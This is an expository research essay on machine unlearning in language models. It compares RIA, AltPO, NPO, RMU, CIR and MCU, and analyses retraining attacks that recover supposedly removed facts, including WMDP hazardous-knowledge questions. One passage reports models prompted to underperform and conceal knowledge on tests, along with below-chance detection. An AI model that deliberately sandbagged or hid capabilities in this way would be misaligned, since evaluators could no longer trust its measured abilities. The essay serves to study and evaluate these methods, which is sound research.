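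$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_w}{p_w^{0}} - \beta\log\frac{p_c}{p_c^{0}}\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. AltPO adds these up over the alternatives and includes a retain term.

If the alternatives are our three wrong years and the loss is averaged over them, AltPO's first gradient is the sum of RIA's and gradient ascent's. The terms that depend on the current probabilities cancel, leaving 1 on the correct logit and −1/3 on each wrong one. The gradient then shrinks as the alternatives become more likely relative to the true answer. For answers of several words, the cancellation is exact only up to the point where the true and false answers diverge, because after that the model is predicting from different text.

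On the 10% version of TOFU, AltPO and NPO did about equally well at imitating a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. But when GPT-4o mini judged whether answers to the forgotten questions were sensible and consistent, AltPO scored 0.86 out of 1, NPO 0.20 and gradient difference 0.01. Mekala and colleagues sampled several alternatives per question so that the model would not become certain of any one. RIA's three wrong options should have the same effect. The result suggests that plausible false answers help the model stay coherent, but it doesn't show whether they would be enough without AltPO's downward push on the true answer, which RIA lacks.

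*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) starts from a similar idea and adds safe answers to gradient ascent to redirect training that would otherwise diverge. Such combinations may not fully remove the squeezing effect. AltPO's loss comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to the thesis on learning dynamics, long training with that method often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair.

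### The objection to fixed answers

All these methods train on, or against, fixed answers. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that this is a mistake. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, prompts the current model with a question whose answer it should forget and samples several answers. It selects one, favouring those least like the original model's answer, trains on it, and repeats the process with the updated model. When asked to name Harry Potter's owl, the model might at first mostly answer "Hedwig" and occasionally "John" or "No idea", and repeated selection makes these two replace "Hedwig". Since the model was already somewhat likely to give these answers, training on them should disturb it less than training on an answer it didn't generate.

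Their evidence against using a fixed reply comes from a model trained to answer every forgotten question with "I don't know". It leaked little under normal questioning, but when they made it continue from the words "The answer is:", it revealed much of what it was supposed to have forgotten, because the training had taught it a way to begin its reply.

This applies only partly to RIA. RIA's false answers differ from question to question and appear where the true answer would go, so supplying the opening words would not skip over them. But the list of false answers is fixed, and RIA trains on them however low a probability the model assigns them. Partial Model Collapse also has weaknesses. Its models often gave hallucinated answers, gibberish or generic refusals, and Scholten and colleagues left its resistance to relearning for future work.

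They also object to training against the true answer because pushing its probability too low can reveal it. They converted 84 TOFU questions to multiple choice and looked at the least likely option. After NPO, when that option's probability was very low, it was often the correct answer, even though they had reworded the correct answers. RIA never trains on the true answer, but its target probability for that answer is also zero.

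## What a fully trained RIA model would still reveal

A model that reached RIA's target would give the correct answer a probability of zero, so it would get every question wrong. But anyone who knew about the training could find the correct answer by picking the one with zero probability.

### Wrong answers as information

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the true answer is zero. Mutual information is a reader's uncertainty about the answer before seeing the weights, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

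$$I(U(\theta), Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta)), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

In their World Health Organization example, if 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the weights indicate the true year 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights reveal 0.53 bits. If they indicate the true year half the time, they reveal nothing. If they indicate the wrong year every time, they reveal the full bit, because the reader can choose the other year.

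RIA would produce that last case on a question with two options, such as whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true year is 1948, so RIA would train the model on "The WHO was founded in 1949", and a fully trained model would answer 1949 with certainty. If the true year had been 1949, RIA would have trained the model on 1948 instead. The final weights would therefore depend on the true answer, which the definition rules out.

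Deeb and Roger use accuracy after retraining as a stand-in for mutual information. High accuracy means the weights hold a lot of information, and accuracy near chance means they probably hold little. By the same logic, accuracy far below chance also means they hold a lot.

### Picking the least likely option

The following four-option example is derived from RIA's loss and is not a published result. For the question about Juan Carlos I, the loss is lowest when the model gives 1978, 1971 and 1973 a probability of 1/3 each and gives the correct year, 1975, zero. If the four years were equally likely beforehand, and the question would have listed the same four whichever was correct, the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, and choosing the model's least likely option removes all of it.

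| Model | Correct option | Each wrong option | Accuracy of the most likely option | Accuracy of the least likely option | Bits readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the answer | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| RIA's optimum | 0 | 1/3 | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Flat target | 1/4 | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

A user who can't see the probabilities can still do this if the model samples its answers. The user repeats the question until all three wrong years have appeared, which takes 5.5 answers on average. A single answer rules out only one year, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

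Image recognition researchers met the same problem when they tried to hide a private attribute, such as a person's age, from anyone reading a network's internal representation of a photo. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, compared two predictions that both give the correct value of a three-valued attribute a probability of 0.33. The first gives the two incorrect values 0.17 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.33 each. A loss that depends only on the correct value's probability is the same for both, although only the first prediction is informative. They warned that minimising the probability of the true value can leak the most information, and trained towards a flat distribution instead. *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks* (2018) also rejects making the attribute's predictor confidently wrong. Its training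 objective brings the predictor's loss back down if it rises above that of random guessing.

### Giving the correct answer equal weight

RIA becomes the flat target if the training data also includes the true statement. Let $\mu$ be the weight of the true statement relative to each false one:

$$L_\mu = -\frac{1}{3+\mu}\left(\mu \log p_c + \sum_{w} \log p_w\right)$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities match the weights, so the optimum is $p_c = \mu/(3+\mu)$. RIA is the case $\mu = 0$, while $\mu = 1$ gives every option a probability of 1/4. For the Years data, with one text per option, using $\mu = 1$ would mean adding 785 true statements to the 2,355 false ones.

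Training on all four options equally, including the correct one, changes the gradient on the correct logit to $p_c - 1/4$. If the model starts with 0.85 on 1975, this training lowers that probability but stops at 0.25. RIA has no such stopping point. In the earlier four-option example, small RIA steps take 1975 out of first place when its probability reaches roughly 0.3 and put it in last place at roughly 0.2. From then on, choosing the least likely option always identifies the correct answer, while the model is still far from the optimum. Stopping RIA between these two points would help with that question, but other questions would reach them at different times.

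The flat target also has the practical advantage that it can be built without the answer key. RIA's training set reveals the answers, because anyone who has the question and the three false statements can work out which option is missing. RIA could even put the date into a model that had never encountered Juan Carlos. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train an ordinary classifier using only "complementary labels", which name a class that an example does not belong to. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to several wrong labels per example. Both papers use losses that account for the labels being wrong, so their classifiers learn to predict the correct class. RIA trains on the false statements as if they were true and produces an inverted model, but its data identifies the right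 answer just as well.

A flat training set contains all four statements whichever one is true, so it can't add information about which is correct. Sun and colleagues used this property in DF-MCQ, a flat-target method that trains on generated questions without requiring their answers. Training on a flat set may still fail to remove information already in the weights.

The list of options can also leak information. Question writers tend to choose wrong years close to the right one. A reader who knew only that an event happened in the twentieth century, with all 100 years equally likely, would have 6.6 bits of uncertainty. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four years listed reduces this to 2 bits. In that wider sense, the flat target reveals 4.6 bits, although it doesn't help the reader choose among the four.

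### From the ideal model to real ones

Finding the correct answer by elimination requires a list of options, but RIA as published trains on free text. After "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in", nearly every token in the vocabulary has a target probability of zero, so the least likely token won't be 1975. A multiple-choice question supplies the list, but it may be possible to recover the answer without one.

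RIA lowers the score of each year missing from the false statements in proportion to that year's probability. If training could adjust every token's score freely, the gap between 1975 and 1976 would therefore narrow but never reverse. A reader could then discard the three years that the model now ranks highest and take the most probable remaining year, 1975. This is almost exactly the displacement that Sun and colleagues describe. A real network shares weights between tokens and might not preserve the order, so this prediction needs an experimental test.

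Real runs also stop well short of the optimum. In Deeb and Roger's main results, RIA lowered accuracy less than gradient difference or RMU did. On many questions the model presumably still ranked the correct option first, so the knowledge could be read from its top answer. The derivation is therefore more useful as a prediction about stronger training, which would lower the score but, past a certain point, make the answers easier to recover.

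Their accuracy figures don't show how often the correct option came last. Suppose a model answered 39 of 157 questions correctly and ranked the correct option last on the other 118. Its accuracy would be about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, but choosing the option it ranked last would give the correct answer 75% of the time. The closest observation from a real model is Scholten and colleagues' finding that, with NPO, an option with a very low probability was often the correct one.

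A model with the flat target's outputs would pass this test, but its weights might still contain the knowledge. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models that had to contain the facts they appeared to have forgotten. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then applied NPO with the lower layers frozen. Those layers did not change during unlearning, so they kept whatever they had encoded about the cities. Yet the models' accuracy on the forgotten people was almost indistinguishable from that of a model that had never learned about them.

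In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) hid knowledge even more simply, by subtracting 10 from the logits of the answers to be forgotten and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The modified models passed all the output-based tests in 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. A similar adjustment could even out four probabilities without changing the knowledge behind them.

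### Accuracy below chance as a warning sign

Clinical psychologists use below-chance scores to detect people who fake memory problems. On a forced-choice test, a person who can't remember should score about as well as a guesser, so someone who scores far worse must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them (Cacioli, 2026, *Below-Chance Blindness*).

Cacioli tried this on three small language models with ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. Qwen-2.5-7B normally scored 54.6% on economics. When the prompt told it to pick the option least likely to be correct, it scored 2.4%, which it could hardly have done without the knowledge. But when the prompt only asked the models to underperform, none of them fell below chance in any of the four subjects. Llama-3-8B mostly shifted its answers towards options E and F, whatever they contained. A model can therefore conceal knowledge without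 scoring below chance. A model that prefers certain positions can also score below chance when it doesn't know the answers, if the correct options are mostly in other positions.

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how to follow up a suspiciously low score. They made models that process both images and text unlearn facts about fictitious people. When one of these models had to choose an option instead of refusing, it answered 19 of 120 four-option questions correctly (15.8%). Random guessing would score that low only about 1% of the time. However, the model ranked the correct option last on only 24.2% of the questions, so picking its lowest-ranked option would have been no better than guessing. Discarding its first choice and guessing among the other three would have given 28.1%. When the researchers rotated the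 options so that each one appeared in every position, accuracy was 27.7%. The low score was therefore probably due more to the order of the options than to inverted knowledge.

Chen and colleagues require that the correct answer rank neither consistently first nor consistently last, because a model that always ranks it last has stored what they call "reversible anti-knowledge". A model at RIA's optimum would fail this check because it would always rank the correct answer last.

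Other researchers' unlearning metrics can reward inversion. *Unlearners Can Lie* treats lower accuracy on WMDP as stronger unlearning, even below the 25% expected from guessing, so a fully trained RIA model would get the best possible score. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) counts accuracy near 25% on four-option questions as success. That fits Deeb and Roger's definition better, although a model can also reach 25% by mixing known and inverted answers, as the 157-question example shows.

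Even four equal probabilities may not be the ideal result, because a model that never learned a fact can still assign higher probabilities to some options than to others. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes a "Streisand effect", in which a model behaves unusually compared with one retrained without the data, and this reveals something about what it forgot. An exactly flat distribution might reveal that someone had targeted Juan Carlos's accession, even though it would not reveal the year.

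Kaleem's never-taught version of GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the averages in two runs were −33 and −36. Much of this drop was general damage, since the correct cities of people no model had learned about also became less likely. But the forgotten people's cities fell by a further 8 to 10. These figures compare the same city across models, so they don't show that the correct city had become the least likely of the twelve in the test. Yang and Yeung also found that gradient ascent and NPO made forgotten facts far less likely than in a model never trained on them. Neither study tested RIA, but its target probability of zero is also lower than a never-taught model would give.

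## Retraining experiments on facts learned in pretraining

The most direct evidence on RIA comes from retraining the unlearned model on correct answers. In this retraining test, Deeb and Roger divide the forgotten questions into two sets, T and V. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the answers to T and then measure its accuracy on V, whose answers don't appear in the fine-tuning data. If accuracy on V returns to its level before unlearning, the unlearned model probably still had most of those facts in its weights.

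### Why T must not give away V

Suppose T includes the release of Pac-Man in 1980 and V includes the accession of Juan Carlos I in 1975. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess the year of the accession. But the unlearning procedure covered both facts. If it trained the model to answer questions about dates incorrectly in general, training on the Pac-Man question could undo that and also restore the correct answer about the accession.

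Earlier researchers measured relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain accuracy on forgotten facts when trained on those same facts. Because this training teaches the answers again, a short relearning time can be interpreted only by comparison with a model that never learned the facts. Producing such a model usually requires another pretraining run. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* similarly criticises evaluations that add substantial new information to the model. Keeping V out of the training data avoids the most obvious form of this problem.

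Deeb and Roger describe the test as a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer chooses an unlearning procedure $U$ and applies it to both sets. The attacker has the resulting weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover V. The best procedure is the one that leaves the strongest attacker with the lowest accuracy:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\right)\right]$$

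The expectation is over random splits of the facts. Retraining on T is only one possible attack. If it succeeds, the facts were still in the weights, but if it fails, a better attack might recover them.

### The Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped questions

Deeb and Roger wanted facts that share little information, that the model already knows from pretraining, and that resemble what a developer might want to remove. They built several datasets that meet these aims to different degrees. For each, they unlearned five groups of 157 questions together, then used four groups (628 questions) as T and the fifth as V.

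They assigned the Years questions to groups at random. Most dates of twentieth-century events are independent, but some pairs might not be. For example, Francisco Franco died two days before Juan Carlos became king, so if T included a question about Franco's death, it would reveal the year of the accession.

For MMLU, T and V came from different subject categories, so if T included a question about wattmeters, V would have no electrical engineering questions. This makes leakage less likely, but it also makes the test harder for the attacker, because whatever the model relearns has to carry over to a different subject.

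WMDP needed the most work because the original set contains near-duplicates. For example, two of its questions ask about the purpose of the same executable file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining on T would teach the answer to the question in V. Deeb and Roger removed such pairs by comparing numerical representations of the questions and answers. The filter was so strict that most of the questions it removed were not really duplicates. They also removed questions that tested a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, and left out chemistry altogether. This left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, a set they called WMDP-Deduped.

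All three datasets test facts learned in pretraining. This mattered, because the recovery rate for RIA and gradient difference was below 35% on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning.

### Unlearning and retraining Llama 3 8B

Deeb and Roger applied RIA, gradient difference and RMU to Llama 3 8B. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) also comes from Li and colleagues, who introduced WMDP. It works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on as the model reads a text. On forget-set text, RMU pushes the activations in some layers towards a fixed random direction:

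$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \sum_t \left\lVert h(t) - c\,u \right\rVert^2$$

Here $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $u$ is the random direction and $c$ sets its length. A retain term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. After training, the later layers receive mostly noise when the input is about the forgotten subject. RMU needs only text on that subject, not questions and answers.

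In the main comparison, all three unlearning methods trained on plain text and stayed within the 5% limit on lost retain accuracy. Retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions.

Deeb and Roger retrained for six epochs (passes through T) with the Lion optimiser, and tried six learning rates, doubling from $10^{-7}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change, and a poor choice can make an attack fail even if the model still has the knowledge. When they tested a technique designed to make models hard to fine-tune, they still recovered the information. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger attributes this to a better learning rate. For each dataset, they ran the retraining test with two random choices of V, took the highest accuracy across the six epochs, and reported the average at the best learning rate.

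The original model went through retraining on T too, and its score is the denominator of the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

Retraining can improve even an intact model's score by giving it practice with the question format. Using the retrained original model as the baseline avoids counting that improvement as recovered knowledge.

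### Accuracy before and after retraining

RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions, and RIA lowered it less. After retraining, all three models were nearly as accurate as the retrained original, with recovery rates above 88% on all three datasets. Deeb and Roger published the accuracies as bar charts without printed values, so 88% is a lower bound for all three methods, not a measurement of RIA.

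They don't explain why RIA suppressed less. One possibility is that its effect on prose didn't carry over to multiple choice. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports this for a different method, which directly lowered the logit of the correct answer. The model stopped producing the answer but could still pick it from four options. This can't be the whole explanation for RIA, because gradient difference trained on the same kind of prose and lowered multiple-choice accuracy more.

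The need to protect other abilities might also have kept the methods from removing the facts. Deeb and Roger checked this by relaxing the 5% limit in stages and then removing it. Retraining often restored accuracy even when they left out the retain term. They examined the trade-off in more detail for RMU on the Years questions, with retain coefficients from 0 to 1,000. At the strongest settings, the model scored 25% on the retained questions, which is chance level, yet its accuracy on V was still high after retraining, so the dates were still recoverable. There are no such detailed results across retain coefficients for RIA, although it was among the methods they tested under the looser limits.

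They also varied the text used for unlearning, but only for RMU and gradient difference on WMDP-Deduped. Besides GPT-4o's plain-text statements, they tried the broader set of documents that accompanies WMDP and the multiple-choice questions themselves. RMU did better than gradient difference on the broader documents, which cover the same subjects but not necessarily the same facts. Gradient difference did best on the multiple-choice questions with the loss restricted to the answer. GPT-4o's statements gave the best balance across the two methods.

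### What a recovery rate of 88% means

The recovery rate doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scores 60% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. But guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model has 28 of the original's 35 points above chance, or 80%. A model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 42%.

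Roger's blog post notes that no method came close to halving accuracy on V after retraining. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because halving accuracy from 60% to 30% would require removing nearly all the knowledge. The 88% figure is more informative, even though its scale is inflated.

Retraining can also raise a model's score above 25% when the model has none of the facts. If the correct option is often the longest, T can teach the model to pick long options. Sondej and Yang found a hint of this in their own retraining tests on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where retraining raised accuracy, but in only 1 of the other 7. These samples are too small to be conclusive. On a set where the longest option is correct 42% of the time, as in the full biology part of WMDP, a model with none of the facts could score 42% by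 always picking the longest option. If the original score was 60%, the recovery rate would be 70%.

For RIA the more serious difficulty is that it suppressed so little in the first place. The following example uses invented accuracies for two unlearned models, with the retrained original at 60%:

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Recovery rate | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
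| Strong suppression | 28% | 56% | 93% | 88% |
| Weak suppression | 52% | 56% | 93% | 50% |

The recovery rate is the same in both rows, although retraining restored most of the lost accuracy in one model and half of it in the other. RIA's result is closer to the lower row and shows that RIA, at the strength Deeb and Roger used, left most of the facts in the model. The result is much weaker evidence about whether RIA hides facts, because the model could still answer many of the questions without any retraining.

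Taking the best epoch and the best learning rate also biases the results towards recovery. If all the measurements were independent, a model that guessed every answer would average 25%, but its best score would be about 31%. Successive epochs of the same run are far from independent, so the bias is smaller than this. Much of it also cancels in the recovery rate, because the same choices raise the original model's score. The bias matters more when judging whether a method has reached chance level.

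Deeb and Roger's uncertainty of 5.5 points in each accuracy comes from the size of the two sets of 157 questions:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{2 \times 157}} \approx 0.055$$

In the example of 53% against 60%, errors of 5.5 points in each figure would make the recovery rate uncertain by about 12 points if the errors were independent. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answer the same questions. Small differences between methods are therefore unreliable, but most of the knowledge survived even with a generous allowance for chance.

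### What the retraining test can miss

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low score after retraining doesn't guarantee removal. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on T might leave the facts in V hidden.

This limitation is especially relevant to RIA because each of its false statements concerns one question. For example, retraining on the date of Pac-Man doesn't contradict the statement that Juan Carlos became king in 1978. If RIA had displaced the facts one by one, training on T would be a poor way to recover the facts in V. The high accuracy after retraining therefore suggests that, at this strength, RIA had not strongly displaced most of them. A stronger version could conceivably displace them and lower the recovery rate without removing any of them.

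The test also takes a lot of compute, because every unlearned model needs a search over retraining settings. It works only for separable facts. The ability to write code, for example, would be hard to divide into a T that doesn't help with V. Deeb and Roger add that safety may not require complete removal, since making information hard enough to extract could suffice. They prefer the stricter standard because people tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

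### Why independent facts come back together

If T contains no information about V, retraining must be repairing something the two sets share. Sondej and Yang illustrate this with a small Llama model and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A training step could make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link to France, but also by disturbing the model's representation of capitals or its tendency to give an answer after "is". They compared the weight changes and found that unlearning the Paris fact affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself. The effect on more distant facts, such as salt containing sodium, was around 10%. An attacker who then trains on the Madrid fact repairs most of what the two facts share, which also restores the Paris fact.

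The rise in a model's loss on ordinary text roughly indicates how much an unlearning method has disturbed components the model also uses for other tasks. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang recorded each model's accuracy when its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. They then continued unlearning and attacked the model by retraining it. Retraining raised accuracy at most to the recorded level, so the unlearning done before the threshold survived, but later unlearning was usually reversible. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which this pattern held, so it may not apply to other models.

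They think this explains Deeb and Roger's results, and they describe Deeb and Roger as allowing a 5% rise in retain loss. The 5% limit actually applied to accuracy on retained questions. A fall in accuracy from 60% to 57%, for example, doesn't correspond to any fixed change in loss, so the two limits aren't directly comparable. The explanation may still be right, since a drop in accuracy of that size suggests considerable disturbance.

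*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examines the same effect in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in that space, called components, along which the activations vary most across the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. The paper argues that these carry features common to many texts, such as their topic, while the many minor components carry details specific to particular texts.

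For each component $v_k$, the paper measured how much of the movement caused by unlearning was reversed by retraining:

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k \rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k \rangle}$$

The activations $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ come from the original, unlearned and retrained models, and the angle brackets denote the part along $v_k$. A value of 1 means that retraining completely reversed the change made by unlearning. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the minor components. The pattern held for gradient-based methods and RMU.

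A simplified model of training predicts this. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps, then

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

for some positive constant $c$. Suppose the exponent for a dominant component is −3 after a certain number of steps. Retraining has then reversed 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03 and the reversal is 3%, and it would take a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. More steps may not help much in practice, because the retraining examples push the minor components in different directions and their effects tend to cancel.

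The derivation assumes that changes to the network are small and roughly linear, and that T and V share their dominant components. It fits the retraining results well, including the finding that the Years dates survived in RMU models that had become useless. RIA trains on the model's outputs, as gradient ascent does, so it might move the same shared components. But RIA was not included in the measurements, and it could produce a different pattern because its false statements give the model something specific to learn about each fact.

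### CIR and Minor Component Unlearning

Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters each weight update so that it does not alter the shared features. A layer's weight update is the product of the activation entering the layer and the gradient returning to it. CIR removes the average and the most common components (24 for activations and 36 for gradients) from both before multiplying them.

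They combined CIR with a loss called MLP breaking. MLPs are the parts of each layer where researchers think the model stores most of its factual knowledge, and the loss pushes their outputs on forget-set text away from their original directions. They stopped training when the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy after retraining fell 80 times as much with CIR as with the best competing method, for which they had allowed a 3% rise in WikiText loss. The ratio is so large because the competing method lowered accuracy by half a point at most, given that accuracy could fall by only about 40 points before reaching chance.

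Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), proposed in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applies the same idea to the loss. It removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating how far to push the activations, so the loss acts mainly on the minor components. MCU can be added to RMU or MLP breaking, with or without CIR.

The paper's retraining test used filtered WMDP questions and Years. In the table, each arrow goes from accuracy after unlearning to accuracy on V after retraining. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) trains a model towards weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. The method called "gradient ascent" in the paper is listed here as gradient difference because it includes ordinary training on a retain set.

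| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Gradient difference | 25.1% → 57.0% | 29.0% → 69.0% | 46.1% → 64.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |
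| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |

The results for gradient difference and RMU largely reproduce Deeb and Roger's finding. On cybersecurity, retraining brought the RMU model back to 54.6%, even though unlearning had cut its MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8%. The combination of MLP breaking, CIR and MCU reached only 31.6% after retraining, with an MMLU score of 64.7%. Replacing MCU with SAM gave 28.5% on cybersecurity, the lowest on that dataset, but did worse than MCU on the other two datasets.

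These percentages are the average probability that the model gives to the correct option, not ordinary accuracies. A model that becomes more confident in its right answers therefore scores higher without knowing more, which could be why gradient difference ended at 69.0% on biology, above the original model's 64.0%. The original model was not retrained in this comparison, so the figures don't give recovery rates as Deeb and Roger define them. As a rough guide, after retraining, RMU's margin above chance on cybersecurity was 91% of the original model's, and the margin for RMU combined with MCU was 20%.

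The test sets were small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions (a fifth of 203) and 29 biology questions (a fifth of 144), so a three-point gap between MCU and SAM could easily be due to chance. The number of components to remove was also chosen partly for low accuracy after retraining, which favours MCU. That choice doesn't seem to have mattered much, because results were similar with anywhere from 4 to 32 components removed.

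A control experiment better supports the explanation. With MLP breaking and CIR in place, removing the 32 most dominant components led to 31.6% on cybersecurity after retraining. Removing 32 components from further down the list gave 36.9%, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as removing none. The benefit therefore came specifically from avoiding the dominant components.

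It is less clear that CIR and MCU remove knowledge. Both, by design, concentrate their changes in features specific to each fact, where training on other facts can't easily reverse them. This is close to the situation in which Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail. A score near chance could mean that the facts are gone, or that each is still in the model but hidden separately.

The paper also tests an attack in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on T. On cybersecurity, this brought the MCU model to 28.7%, a lower score than ordinary retraining produced. But this attack also used only T, so it would have the same trouble recovering facts that were each hidden separately.

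The CIR and MCU experiments did not include RIA, although Guo and colleagues' comparison on the Years questions did. CIR can filter the updates from any unlearning loss, so a researcher could combine it with RIA to test whether the false answers still suppress the true ones when the updates can't act on the shared features.

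## Retraining experiments on facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also ran the retraining test on invented facts, which Llama 3 could not have learned in pretraining. Retraining recovered little of this knowledge after RIA had suppressed it. This is the best evidence so far that training on wrong answers can remove knowledge from a model's weights, but the result may hold only for facts the model learned by fine-tuning.

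### The Random Birthdays experiment

Deeb and Roger wanted one dataset whose facts were certain to be independent, so they created Random Birthdays, which pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. One question is when Aidan Li was born, with 1961, 1958, 1965 and 1994 as the choices. The correct answer is 1965, so RIA trains the model on statements that give the year as 1961, 1958 or 1994. Knowing Aidan Li's birth year doesn't help anyone infer that Alla Nelles, another invented person, was born in 1936.

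The drawback of invented birthdays is that the model must first learn them. Deeb and Roger taught them by fine-tuning, then applied each unlearning method. Afterward, they retrained the model on four fifths of the birthdays and tested it on the rest. The retain set consisted of MMLU questions, so unlearning did not train the model to keep any of the invented birthdays.

The recovery rate for facts added by fine-tuning was below 35% with RIA and gradient difference, compared with more than 88% for facts learned in pretraining. The rate stayed high with RMU.

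### What a recovery rate below 35% means

The 35% is a ratio of two accuracies. Since the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35%. Deeb and Roger applied the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its highest accuracy was 31.2%. That is above the 25% expected from guessing, but the best score from guessing over many epochs and learning rates would be about as high. The RIA model was therefore at most four points above a model with nothing to recover, and the uncertainty in each accuracy is up to 5.5 points.

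A simple model gives an idea of how much could be left. Suppose the unlearned model still knows a share $k$ of the birthdays and guesses the others. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + 0.25(1-k)$$

An accuracy of 35% corresponds to $k = 13\%$. Adding the full 5.5 points of uncertainty to the accuracy raises $k$ to 21%. If a model that knows nothing would score 31.2% rather than 25%, an accuracy of 35% corresponds to a $k$ of only about 6%. So retraining made at most about a fifth of the birthdays accessible, and possibly none.

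RMU's result shows that the test can recover invented birthdays that are still in the model. All the birthdays have the same form, so if RIA had mainly disrupted how the model handled birth years, training on some of them should have restored the others through the shared repair that Sondej and Yang describe. RIA's low score suggests that it also changed whatever was specific to each person.

RIA may still have displaced the birthdays one by one, which retraining on other people's birthdays would do little to undo. Gradient difference provides some evidence against this explanation, because it produced a similarly low recovery rate without teaching the model any false years.

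RIA might also have taught the model to rank the correct year last. If so, retraining on the 628 questions could have taught it to choose the lowest-ranked year, and it could have applied that rule to the test questions. The low test score is only weak evidence against this possibility, because six epochs of fine-tuning might not be enough to learn the rule. Checking how often the model ranked the correct year last would be a more direct test.

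### The duplicate names

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, reported the opposite result, that retraining recovered the information after unlearning. In the dataset used then, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger noticed the mistake because a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names. They replaced the duplicates with unique pairs of names and years and repeated the experiment. This time, retraining could not recover most of the birthdays after RIA or gradient difference. The conclusions about the other three datasets did not change.

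They don't explain why a few duplicates had such a large effect. Leakage between the two sets of questions is not an obvious explanation, because if a name had one birth year in the retraining set and another in the test set, retraining would teach the wrong answer and lower the score. Perhaps the model needed more fine-tuning because of the contradictory birthdays, and this fixed all the birthdays more firmly in its weights, but no experiment has tested this. The corrected result held over several runs of fine-tuning and unlearning, all on this one dataset. Since the first result reversed so easily, a replication with other invented facts would be valuable.

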